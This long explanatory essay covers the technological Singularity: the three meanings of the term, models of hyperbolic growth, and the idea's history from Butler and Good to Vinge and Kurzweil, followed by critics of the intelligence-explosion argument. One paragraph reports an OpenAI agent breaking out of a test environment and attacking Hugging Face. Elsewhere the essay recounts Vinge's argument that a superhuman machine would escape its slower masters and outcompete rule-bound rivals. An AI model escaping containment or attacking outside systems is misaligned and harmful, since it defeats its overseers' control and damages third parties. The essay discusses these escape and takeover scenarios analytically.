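# The Technological Singularity: the intelligence-explosion argument and the popular image of AGI, robots and virtual reality

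## What "the Singularity" means

The technological Singularity is a supposed point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known argument for it in 1965, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later named it, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized both the argument and the name in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. For decades, most of the discussion took place outside universities, in popular books, internet forums and small workshops.

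In 2026 the heads of several technology companies began to announce that the singularity had arrived. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". The founders of Stripe, a payments company, told investors in August that the world had entered it on 1 January and that they had run the firm on that basis since. Demis Hassabis, chairman of Google DeepMind, said humanity was only in its "foothills".

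People who say the Singularity has begun do not all mean the same thing. Stripe's founders, who conceded that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", saw economic signs of it in a burst of new businesses, with sign-ups to Stripe rising 50% in a year. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) prints in full a speech that Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, gave to the International Monetary Fund that October. He used the word to mean AI speeding up scientific research until humans struggle to keep pace. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also says we are in the Singularity, but *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that he expects a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine, whereas Kurzweil's version has an unmistakable break.

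### Three claims under one name

The most useful sorting is still the one that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research nonprofit. He found three schools of thought. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and then gathered most of the discussion into much the same three groups. (One of his leftovers is the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down, which is nearly the reverse of what most people have in mind.)

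The first claim is that progress keeps accelerating. People use technology to make more technology, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. Most of us expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as the past ones did, so the amount of change will surprise us. Kurzweil is the chief advocate of this view. Growing populations, printing presses and universities could produce this acceleration without a thinking machine.

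The second meaning is that nobody can predict the future beyond some point. Human brains have so far done all the inventing and planning, and our expectations rest on how humans behave. Once something cleverer takes over that work, those expectations become unreliable. Similarly, to predict the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you would have to play chess as well as it does. This was the original sense of the term. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

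The third claim comes from Good. Designing machines is a kind of mental work, so a machine better than people at all mental work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a successor better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

People often run these together, and Vinge's essay draws on all three. But each could be true while the other two are false.

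If progress keeps doubling on a steady schedule because more people with better tools are working on it, the first claim would hold without any machine designing its own successor, and forecasts would be fairly accurate. Kurzweil's method depends on that accuracy, since he gets his dates by extending such curves.

Unpredictability can also arise without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human ability stays constant while machine ability rises by the same amount every year and eventually overtakes it. From then on, machines are more intelligent than we are, and Vinge's worry applies in full. The crossing might look sudden to us, despite the steady progress, because we are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence below our own.

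An intelligence explosion does not require a history of acceleration. Clark told an audience of economists that for half a century most countries have employed more and more researchers and got less out of each one. If that is the long-run trend, the first claim is doubtful, but an explosion could still begin once machines took over the design work. An explosion also would not have to make the future completely unpredictable. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict, with some confidence, who will win.

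The three claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute post argues this with the example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Someone who extends that law to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that the future can be predicted and that much smarter chip designers would work no faster than human ones. So evidence for one claim does not carry over to the others. A chart of falling computing costs, for example, may support the first claim without supporting the third.

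### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets the threshold at a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He also describes two lower levels, a machine that matches the average person and one that surpasses the most intelligent person. Good's reasoning is about the move from the second of these to superintelligence. AGI could in principle exist for a long time without that move ever happening.

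Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI helps to build more capable AI. It need not be explosive. If the first round adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points in total. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines designing better machines, and it requires gains that sustain themselves. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute post's analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, self-improvement runs away if each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size.

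Much confusion in the news comes from this gap. Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. That is good evidence that AI helps build AI, but it doesn't show whether each round of AI improvement yields more than the round before.

Machines might also get faster without getting smarter. Chalmers treats a "speed explosion" and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, though he thinks they would work well together. Vinge had earlier illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at enormous speed, doubting that even a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight.

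### Two kinds of growth

Discussions of the Singularity rely heavily on growth curves, and two are easy to confuse. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes half as long as the last.

The speed explosion shows how the second kind could come about. Suppose computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. With human designers, speed doubles every two years, which is exponential growth. If the designers are instead programs running on the computers they design, the first doubling still takes two years. But each doubling also doubles the speed at which they think, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months.

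| Doublings so far | Speed (start = 1) | Year reached, constant doubling time | Year reached, doubling time halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 3.875 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 3.999996 |

A quantity has to double infinitely many times to reach infinity. If each doubling takes two years, this never happens, so an exponential curve is finite on every date, however steep it gets. On the hyperbolic path, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before the end of year 4. The twentieth comes about two minutes before the year ends.

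An exponential curve has no special date at which it "takes off", because any stretch of it looks like any other stretch drawn to a different scale. Growth with shrinking doubling times reaches infinity by a particular date only if those times shrink fast enough. If the doublings took 2 years, then 1 year, then two-thirds of a year, then half a year (2 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), growth would keep speeding up, but the total time would also increase without limit, so growth would never reach infinity.

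Hardly anyone expects a real infinity. Chalmers notes that the known laws of physics rule it out, but that the limits may lie very far above human brains, so a process that stops at them could still be drastic. Sandberg complains that the word "Singularity" has misled critics into thinking that some quantity must go to infinity, so they dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He has a point, because a model that goes to infinity in year 4 may still describe year 3 quite well. The infinity then means that something the model leaves out must become important before year 4.

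### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. In the last column of the table, speed equals 4 divided by the number of years left until year 4. The formula has a singularity at year 4, because speed goes to infinity as that year approaches and the formula then requires dividing by zero.

In the 1870s, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the word more loosely, without reference to infinity. He used "singular points" to mean points where a tiny cause decides between very different outcomes. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his examples of a rock balanced on a mountainside and a spark that kindles a forest. Maxwell wrote that prediction "becomes impossible" at such points.

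The term also draws on black holes. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, a singularity is a breakdown in spacetime, and the theory predicts one inside a typical black hole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many physicists take this as a sign that the theory has failed there rather than as a description of something real. The event horizon is the surface around a black hole from inside which nothing, including light, can escape, so an outside observer never sees what happens within. Vinge's image of discarded models resembles the theory's failure at the centre, while his image of science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" resembles the horizon.

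The horizon metaphor also suits the announcements of 2026 because a person who falls through an event horizon notices nothing unusual, and no measurement on the spot could reveal that she has crossed it. Clark called his speech "Inside the Event Horizon", but if life feels perfectly normal on both sides of the horizon, the claim to have crossed it is very hard to check.

### The popular image

Most people know the idea from pictures and stories about humanoid robots, machines that revolt against their makers, and people who live in simulated worlds. None of this appears in the three claims. A program can design a better program without a face or legs, a machine can outthink us without wanting anything from us, and fast progress gives nobody an obvious reason to move into a simulation. Yet the image influences even expert comment. In July 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke out of a test environment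 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the Singularity, because the AI had not begun to set its own goals or sustain itself. Those are criteria for a machine revolt, and an intelligence explosion might or might not meet them. Parts of the image do appear in the literature, since Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results and Kurzweil expected people to merge with computers. This leaves open whether the argument for an intelligence explosion implies any of the image, perhaps with a further premise about what machines would want or what people would choose, or whether the robots and virtual worlds came from somewhere else and became associated with the idea.

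Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Old texts can show who claimed what, and when, but not whether they were right. Careful reasoning can lay out the steps from a clever machine to an intelligence explosion, so that a critic has to say which step fails. Mathematical models show how much the outcome depends on a few quantities, above all on whether improvements get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them, but those quantities still have to be measured. Long historical series can show whether growth has sped up, and the record of past predictions gives some idea of how far to trust the next date. Measurements inside AI companies come closest to observing the self-improvement loop itself, though the companies control much of the data. Surveys of researchers and believers measure what those people expect more than what machines will do. Counts of robots in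 films and press pictures can establish what audiences were shown, but finding out whether those images changed anyone's expectations requires studies of the audiences, preferably experiments.

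## How the idea was put together: texts from 1863 to 2005

Histories of the Singularity often begin with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" that *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had come out less than four years earlier.

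Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, with the lever as its common ancestor. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. In his account, machines evolved through their usefulness to people instead of natural selection. People were also giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and he wrote that this power would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He predicted that we would find ourselves the inferior race "in the course of ages".

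Butler described machines as our successors, but he anticipated very little else of the later argument. In his account, human engineers make all the improvements. He knew that machines already helped to make other machines, but he expected humans to keep control of their reproduction, and he joked that people would love to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". He supposed machines would treat us about as kindly as we treat horses and dogs, because they would still need us. He then called for every machine to be destroyed, adding that if this was impossible, our servitude had already begun.

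It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline Luke Muehlhauser compiled under the username lukeprog (2012) while he ran the Singularity Institute, lists the letter as the first warning that machine intelligence might threaten human existence. But in the letter, humans survive as domestic animals and are "probably better off" for it.

Butler later developed the ideas in his novel *Erewhon*, as The Press recalled in 1935. In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme. lukeprog quotes his conclusion that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and he cited *Erewhon* as the precedent.

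Butler had imagined human engineers improving machines over ages. Turing thought the change might come soon enough to matter to his listeners' children, and that machines would improve by learning from experience. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He did not describe them designing better machines, so his prediction that machines will overtake us would hold even if they improved at a steady rate.

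### Von Neumann at second hand

The word "singularity" entered this history through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician whose work shaped the design of the modern computer and who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), for the American Mathematical Society. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. These seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

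Ulam recorded nothing else about the conversation with von Neumann, including its date or which of them had put the idea that way. He did not put the sentence in quotation marks, although he did for the one before it, in which von Neumann wondered whether humanity might lose interest in science. When he sent a draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) explained that he had written it "in haste" to meet a deadline. He may have remembered the gist well, but the exact wording is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

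The sentence also has nothing to do with thinking machines. Ulam described von Neumann's work on a theory of automata elsewhere in the memoir, but did not connect it to the sentence. In his own article, *Can We Survive Technology* (Fortune, 1955), von Neumann worried that technology had outgrown the territory and political organisation available to contain it. He was writing about acceleration, the first of the three claims that people now call the Singularity.

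Popular accounts have exaggerated this. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* credits von Neumann as the first to speak of "a looming event horizon in human history", a phrase Ulam never used. Forbes printed Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own words and dated it 1958. Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that von Neumann was already dead by then.

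Von Neumann's better claim to a place in this history rests on lectures that far fewer people quote. In 1948 and 1949 he considered automata that build other automata. He argued that a simple automaton can only produce things simpler than itself, but that above a certain critical size the process can become "explosive", because each automaton can produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". lukeprog reprints the passages and calls them a precursor of the intelligence explosion. That seems right, since they describe machines making better machines and a threshold below which the process dies out. But von Neumann was talking about complexity and reproduction rather than intelligence, and he did not say in those passages how fast the process would go.

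### Good's earlier versions

Good had been one of Turing's codebreakers at Bletchley Park during the war. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the concept to his 1965 paper. In that paper, Good cited three of his own earlier pieces for the idea of an intelligence explosion, the oldest a book review from 1951. He remarked that people seldom made the point "outside of science fiction", so he did not regard it as his own discovery.

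Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) is mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Good wrote that a good enough machine could "be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. People would hand all the problems of science to machines and no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

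Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million passed in human form. He concluded that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a human baby would take many times the money, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. The builders would then educate the machine, show it how it had been built and have it design a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size.

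In this essay, Good predicted an "explosive development in science" and explained in a note that he meant progress far faster than any science had ever known. He did not speak of an explosion of intelligence until 1965. The difference matters for anyone checking the prediction, because machines could speed up science enormously without ever getting cleverer.

He was also less sure of himself than his later reputation suggests. He thought it "odds on" that machines would face no ceiling, but he allowed that they might hit one and end up only as very useful reference tools. In that case, he put his hopes in specially bred human geniuses. One of the book's editors added a note saying that some problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a long time to solve. The editor's example was psychical research. Critics still raise the same objection, with better examples.

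### What the 1965 paper contains

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass" any human being, "however clever", in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good wrote, an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

Good defined ultraintelligence so strictly that a machine that did most mental work superbly but had no talent for engineering would not qualify. The first step of the argument, that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, is therefore true by definition. The difficulty is whether anyone can build such a machine and whether each improved design leads to another, which critics dispute.

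In the next sentence, which is the famous one, Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The proviso applies only to the claim about the last invention. On Good's account, an unruly machine would still set off the explosion, but people might then need to keep inventing. Good offered no method of control. He expected to get one by asking the machine, which works only if the machine is already cooperative.

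Many people drop the proviso. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence after "ever make". Good is partly responsible, because he left the proviso out himself when he repeated the line about the last invention in his conclusions, more than forty pages later.

Good's opening sentence gets even less attention: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Gizmodo counts it among the ideas that people almost always leave out when they quote him. It is a much stronger claim than the one about the last invention, because it implies that delay is dangerous. Good barely argued for it. He said that the machine would give humanity "a good chance of surviving indefinitely", and that machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those the machines themselves would cause. He did not explain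 which danger was so pressing, or why ordinary scientists could not deal with it.

Both of those remarks come from a passage in which he tried to put a price on the machine. An economist had estimated the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He meant that it might do harm on the same scale, since the human race might become redundant, even though he had said within the same three pages that our survival depended on the machine. In autobiographical notes written late in life, in 1998, which James Barrat quotes in his book *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that the word "survival" should be "extinction".

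Good was partly making a case for funding. Simulating a brain at ten dollars per artificial neuron would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than a thousandth of a Keynes. He also answered the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when people could make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, one costing twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

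### The theory of the brain

All this fills about four of the paper's fifty-eight pages. The longest section, at twenty pages, is about how groups of nerve cells store memories. Good believed nobody could design the first ultraintelligent machine without knowing more about human thought, so he set out to take "more of the magic out of the brain".

Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. An assembly is a large group of neurons, scattered over the brain's cortex, that is active as a unit for up to half a second and stands for a single element of thought, such as a word. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups within an assembly. When the assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. A person's next thought depends on sensory input, the assembly now active and all the subassemblies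 still active from the last few moments. According to this theory, two ideas are associated largely because they share subassemblies.

His best illustration is a man reciting the digits of pi from memory. If the brain had only one assembly for each digit, the man would get stuck, because a 5 leads to a 9 in one place and to a 3 in another. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch he has learned, the last six digits always determine the next one, as 415926 leads to 5. Each digit leaves behind subassemblies that fade at different rates, so those still active record which digits came recently and in what order, which is enough to determine the next digit.

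Good had a similar account of meaning. If people can express each proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that stores only the meaning has 100 times fewer items to store and 10,000 times fewer associations between pairs of them. An intelligent machine would need the same reduction, so it would have to work with meanings.

From this he derived a sketch of the machine as a very large artificial neural network, with huge numbers of parts working at once. It would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and would need great facility with ordinary language. He predicted the course of AI far better than most people writing in the 1960s, though his idea of linking the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters was not taken up. He thought most of the difficulty would lie in reaching the intelligence of an ape.

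Two remarks in the paper relate to the popular image of AGI. Good believed the machine would be easier to educate if it were "somewhat of a robot", because a robot's activity is concrete, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require a body. He also declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them, but he added that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

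### Vinge gives it a name

Vernor Vinge first put the word "singularity" and the idea together in print in a one-page column for the magazine *Omni*. His own list of references dates the column to January 1983, page 10. At least one web page gives 1993, probably through confusion with his better-known paper. In the column he wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He presented this partly as a problem for science-fiction writers, who now had to put a nuclear war in between to slow progress if they wanted an intelligible future more than a century away.

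In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge finds another way round the difficulty. Every character misses the Singularity, so he doesn't have to say what it was like. A few hundred people have sealed themselves inside bubbles in which time stands still, and they come out to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared. The later they left, the more advanced their equipment, so the survivors can see how fast technology was advancing near the end. They argue about whether humanity was wiped out or turned into something greater, and Vinge never settles the question.

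Vinge made the term famous with a paper he presented in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor. The paper circulates under several titles. In the version called *Technological Singularity*, Vinge named his predecessors and said where he disagreed with them. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it we would only get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought Good had understood the runaway but had not followed it to "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be our tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

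Vinge also explained why progress would be so fast. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. A mind that ran such trials faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals, and it could create more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". He called the result "an exponential runaway", although growth is faster than exponential if each round is shorter than the last.

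He did not assume that the superhuman mind would be a computer. He listed four ways in which science might produce one.

| Route | Whose intelligence becomes superhuman | Needs a stand-alone AI? | Depends on better computer hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers that "wake up" | A machine's | Yes | Yes |
| Large networks that "wake up" | The network's, together with its users' | Not entirely, since the users are part of it | Yes |
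| Intimate links between people and computers | A person's, with the machine's help | No | Yes |
| Biological improvement of the brain | A person's | No | No |

Two of these routes, computer links and biology, could bring about the Singularity without anyone building an independent thinking machine. Good had mentioned close partnerships between people and computers, but as a stopgap until the ultraintelligent machine arrived. Vinge thought these partnerships might bring about the Singularity before such a machine was built. He called this approach intelligence amplification, and argued that it was probably much easier than pure AI because "in humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved". He guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

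Some of his suggested projects were modest, such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments or treating the internet as a joint tool of people and machines. Others were more ambitious. He estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but recognized that adding new paths to an adult brain would be vastly harder, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos whose brains would grow around the electronics.

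Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be safer, but he was disappointed. He argued that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that humans have evolved over millions of years to be rivals. A creature designed from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge also did not trust Good's idea of a docile machine. He asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Given years of their own time, the prisoners would surely find a way out. He also doubted that built-in rules would help, because rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able, and competition would favour machines without them. The first argument relies on an analogy, while the second relies on incentives and assumes that nobody could enforce a ban. Vinge stated this assumption himself, claiming that progress towards the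 goal would continue even if every government were "in deadly fear" of it.

He did describe what failure would look like, which too few texts in this literature do. If brains were far more powerful than most people at the time believed, or if the philosophers who denied that machines could think were right, we would have excellent machines, but hardware would stop improving and progress would end because nobody could automate the design work.

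### Moravec, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil change the meaning

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already estimated the computing power of the human brain in *Mind Children* (1988). He scaled up from the retina and compared the result with the steady growth in the power of computers. Vinge relied on this kind of comparison when he argued that the singularity was near. Good had needed an account of how memory works before he could say anything about building his machine. Moravec's comparison changed the debate, because readers could now look on a chart for the date when computers would match the brain's estimated power.

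Moravec saw the machines of his title as our children and thought we should be content to let them take our place. People who preferred to come along could do so by mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. He described a robot surgeon working down through the brain of a patient who stays awake, replacing each layer with a simulation. He also revived Good's claim about survival, this time with an argument. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Moravec admits that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but says that sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the swelling sun will threaten it too, and that only a fast-growing culture has a chance of outlasting them. This is a reason to build the machines eventually, but it gives little reason to hurry, since asteroids on that scale are very rare and the sun has billions of years left.

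As a teenager in 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote an excited essay about what happens to computing speeds once computers do the research. In 2000 he helped to found the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and by 2001 he was writing, in *Creating Friendly AI*, about how to give a self-improving AI the right goals. He pictured a program rewriting its own code, so hardware trends mattered less to him than to Moravec. The institute stated that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and that it did not see its job as predicting whether things would go well or badly.

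With this the Singularity became an engineering problem that people might or might not solve before the explosion began. Good had said something similar in 1959, and in 1970 he had proposed an association to study the matter. The institute also rejected the film version of the danger, calling the "robot rebellion" the stuff of science fiction. It worried instead about machines that would compete, without malice, for the scarce resources people need to live. In this circle the word came to mean Good's explosion more than Vinge's limit on predicting the future, and in 2010 Chalmers reported that people often called the explosion "the singularity".

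The best-selling version of the idea, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* (2005), differs again from the earlier ones. It describes the Singularity as the culmination of a merger between people and their technology, leading to "a world that is still human but that transcends our biological roots". There would be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality". The merger would happen mostly through nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells that would travel through the brain's capillaries and connect its neurons to computers. Kurzweil grouped the coming changes under genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. By "robotics" he chiefly meant AI of human level and beyond, which probably made it harder for readers to separate the Singularity from robots.

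Kurzweil made one of Vinge's four routes the main one. Vinge expected the Singularity to follow almost at once when a superhuman mind appeared, whereas Kurzweil expected a machine to pass as human in conversation by 2029 but put the Singularity in 2045, when the machine part of our civilisation's intelligence would vastly outweigh the biological part. He kept the comparison with an event horizon but thought we could say a good deal about life beyond it, and described that life at length, so Vinge's original reason for choosing the word "Singularity" mostly no longer applied.

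Vinge had considered the merger twelve years earlier and was less comfortable with it. He imagined humans becoming their own successors and living for as long as they liked. After a few thousand years, he said, a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop", while one that did grow would eventually look back on the person it had once been and might feel no kinship with them. Kurzweil answered that a gradual enough change preserves the person, as the slow replacement of the body's cells does already. Philosophers have not settled which of them is right. Good's argument does not resolve the question, because it concerns what machines could design and has no premise about people merging with them.

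## The intelligence-explosion argument and its critics

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once there was an ultraintelligent machine. With the steps he skipped put back in, his reasoning goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
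4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
5. So that machine can design one better than itself.
6. Each gain in ability makes possible a further gain at least as large.
7. So machine ability keeps climbing and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The argument is sound through line 5 if humans manage to build the first machine. Good never stated line 6. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) points out that even the idea of one AI building a second, which then builds a third, is only implicit in Good's paper. Repetition alone is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because improvements that shrink quickly may add up to very little.

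### Chalmers's version

Chalmers gave the argument its most careful form in 2010. He distinguishes "AI" (at least as intelligent as the average person), "AI+" (more intelligent than any person) and "AI++" (superintelligence). He argues that AI will arrive before long, AI+ soon after, and AI++ soon after that. He allows centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after", and each claim carries the condition "absent defeaters".

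Chalmers has two arguments for expecting AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. Some philosophers reply that a simulated brain might not really understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by judging intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that produced superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood what it was doing.

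In Chalmers's argument, the step from AI to AI+ requires that people built the AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction and brain simulation are not extendible, because better reproduction does not produce more intelligent children and a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. He thought machine learning was extendible, because people would soon find a better learning algorithm.

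In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) objected that this confuses being good at a task with being able to get better at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but recognising speech had done nothing to improve deep learning. Human researchers had made all the improvements to deep learning, with difficulty. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, answered six of Walsh's objections and thought this was probably the strongest. The distinction still holds, but the example is out of date. Ord lists cases in which AI has found better ways of training neural networks and a faster way of multiplying matrices, which is most of the work of running them. AI now also writes code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, so it has some ability at AI research, which a speech recogniser lacks.

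The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. It needs a premise he left out, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. According to this thesis, an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can build a system 10% more intelligent than itself, and each later system can do the same. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations of 10% gains are enough to reach it.

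The table shows what happens if the thesis fails. In each column the first machine builds a successor 10% better than itself.

| Generations | Gain stays at 10% | Gain shrinks slowly (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% …) | Gain halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.55 | 1.21 |

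If the gain halves each time, a possibility Chalmers himself raises, machines end up about 21% more intelligent than the first one and stay there. Yampolskiy replies that diminishing returns need not mean a ceiling, because a sum like 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. That is true, but with gains that shrink this way, reaching 100 times the starting level would take about 60 billion billion generations. The generations would have to get shorter extremely quickly for anyone to notice an explosion. Ord takes that possibility seriously. If the time each generation takes falls towards zero fast enough, even a fixed number of points per generation can carry ability past any level by a finite date.

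Chalmers gives one piece of evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since there were surely people more intelligent than Turing who could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the thesis without much support, though they don't show that it is false. Chalmers had called the thesis the most promising place to attack his argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators in a journal's special issue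 on his paper concentrated on it.

Chalmers's "defeaters" are whatever stops a system, human or artificial, from using its ability to create intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy, and others are motives. People might decide against building AI+, governments might ban it, or AI+ systems might be intelligent enough to see that creating successors was not in their interests. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely thing to prevent a singularity. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the government would not try to stop the research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

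He concedes that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there, and says that this makes little difference. But it matters to anyone who wants a forecast, because if a shortage of computer chips is only a defeater, his conclusion could be true in a world where chips are always short and no explosion ever happens.

### Returns on reinvestment

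*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) turns Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow into a question about investment. An AI can spend mental work on getting itself better software or more hardware, and the question is how much extra mental work it gets back. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He had already compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, and here he works through the comparison with numbers. Enrico Fermi ran the first human-made chain reaction in a Chicago rackets court on 2 December 1942. Its growth depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons,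 those released immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

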